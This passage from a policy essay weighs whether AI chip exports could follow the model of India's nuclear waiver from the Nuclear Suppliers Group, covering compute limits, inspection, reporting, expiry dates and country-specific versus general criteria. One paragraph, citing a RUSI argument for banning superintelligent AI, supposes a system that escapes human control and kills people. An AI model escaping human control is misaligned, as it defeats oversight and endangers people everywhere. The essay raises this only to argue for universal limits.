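Inspectors could count the chips and confirm where they were, but learning what the chips had computed would be much harder. How much this matters depends on the limit set for a single run. A site with 100,000 H100s, working at 40 percent of capacity, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, which is within the range that published draft agreements propose, a forbidden run could take less than 1 percent of the year's work, and an inspector who could account for the other 99 percent might still miss it. If the limit were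 10²⁷, the country would have to hide about four fifths of the year's work, which would be very difficult at a site open to inspection.

The exporters would also have to find inspectors. India's deal could rely on the IAEA, but AI has no equivalent. The 2025 rule relied on American officials and on private assessors accredited by an American program, and many governments would not want these people in a national AI center. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. That might be easier to accept, but the institute specializes in testing models and would need new skills to audit data centers.

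Reporting would be the easiest part of the NSG waiver to improve. Few companies make advanced chips, so officials could compare sellers' reports with buyers' reports. Sellers that use the new exception for American-owned companies in the five named countries already report monthly, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The exporters could also revive the public dashboard.

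Finally, the waiver would cover what happens if something goes wrong. India's waiver lets any NSG member call a meeting, for instance after a nuclear test. For AI, the grounds for a meeting might be missing chips, a serious incident, or a model with a prohibited ability. Cutting off chip supplies would hurt less at first than cutting off reactor fuel, because chips already delivered would keep running and the country would fall behind only as they aged. A supplier could ask for its chips back, but it could never be sure it had recovered every copy of a model.

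All of these terms would quickly become outdated. The bureau declined in 2025 to set national caps beyond 2027, citing changes in security needs, world politics and the AI industry. An AI waiver with no end date, like India's nuclear waiver, would soon allow too much or too little. The expiry date for G42 and Core42 is a better model. Renewal would let exporters update the limits and review the country's record, although each renewal would be another opportunity for lobbying.

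### A named country or general criteria?

A deal for one country is quicker to make than general criteria, and the seller can fit it to the risk. Washington wanted the UAE's help with Iran, and the upgrade strengthened relations and created revenue for American companies, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). General criteria could hardly have rewarded the UAE for its help in a particular war.

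General criteria let other governments see what they must do, and complain if they do it and are still refused. The 2025 rule partly provided such criteria, because any company outside the embargoed countries could read the requirements and apply. But it listed its 18 favored partners by name and set no test that India could try to pass to join them.

Gayed, writing for investors, argues that the rule's caps amounted to central planning and drove allied governments towards suppliers outside the United States. This is a fair objection to low caps, which would have applied to many countries that had done nothing wrong. It's a weaker objection to published security conditions, because a careful seller might not want a buyer that refuses to say where its chips are.

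The NSG granted India's waiver before setting general criteria, and Washington risks making the same mistake in the Gulf, since other buyers will compare any later criteria with what the UAE received. Unlike India's waiver, however, the Emirati companies' approvals expire, so Washington could make renewal depend on criteria that apply to everyone.

For now, a special deal on chips does little harm to any norm, because no country has given up advanced AI in return for a promise about how others would behave. That would change if countries made such a trade in a treaty. Governments might try to write the exceptions into the treaty itself, as the NPT did when it recognized five nuclear-weapon states. But a cutoff date like the NPT's would encourage governments to finish powerful systems before it, and they might have time to, because a training run takes months rather than the years a bomb program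 takes.

Some proposals leave no room for national exemptions. Several draft agreements would cap training runs everywhere. *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI and written by a former British defence secretary, argues for prohibiting AI far more capable than people. If such a system could escape human control and kill people everywhere, exempting one friendly country would endanger the governments that granted the exemption. India's bombs never posed that kind of threat to the supplier countries that approved its waiver.

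The best arrangement would probably hold every country to any ceiling meant to prevent a worldwide catastrophe. Access to chips below that ceiling could depend on published criteria, with named countries approved for a few years at a time. The United States and China would have to accept the ceiling first. This judgment is based on one nuclear exemption and a few recent chip deals.

### Which programs would it suit?

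A waiver would best suit a government that buys its chips abroad, wants AI mainly for its economy, and can open most of its data centers without revealing military secrets. The UAE and Saudi Arabia come close, since both depend on American chips and have openly acknowledged companies that can formally accept the conditions. Brazil or Indonesia might fit if they built national programs of similar size. India would fit if exporters restricted its chip supply, though it would probably insist again on deciding for itself which sites were civil.

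A negotiated exemption would suit a military AI program badly. Exporters would supply the civil half of the program, but the civil and military halves could share every model, and inspectors would never see the military half, which is the one that worries neighboring countries. Even a peaceful program would be a poor candidate if it publishes its model weights, because anyone could download a model that the exporters meant to allow in only one country.

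The model does not apply to the United States or China. American companies design the leading chips, and China is developing its own, so promising to supply chips would win few concessions from either country. They would have to limit each other by treaty, with each agreeing to stop something the other objected to.
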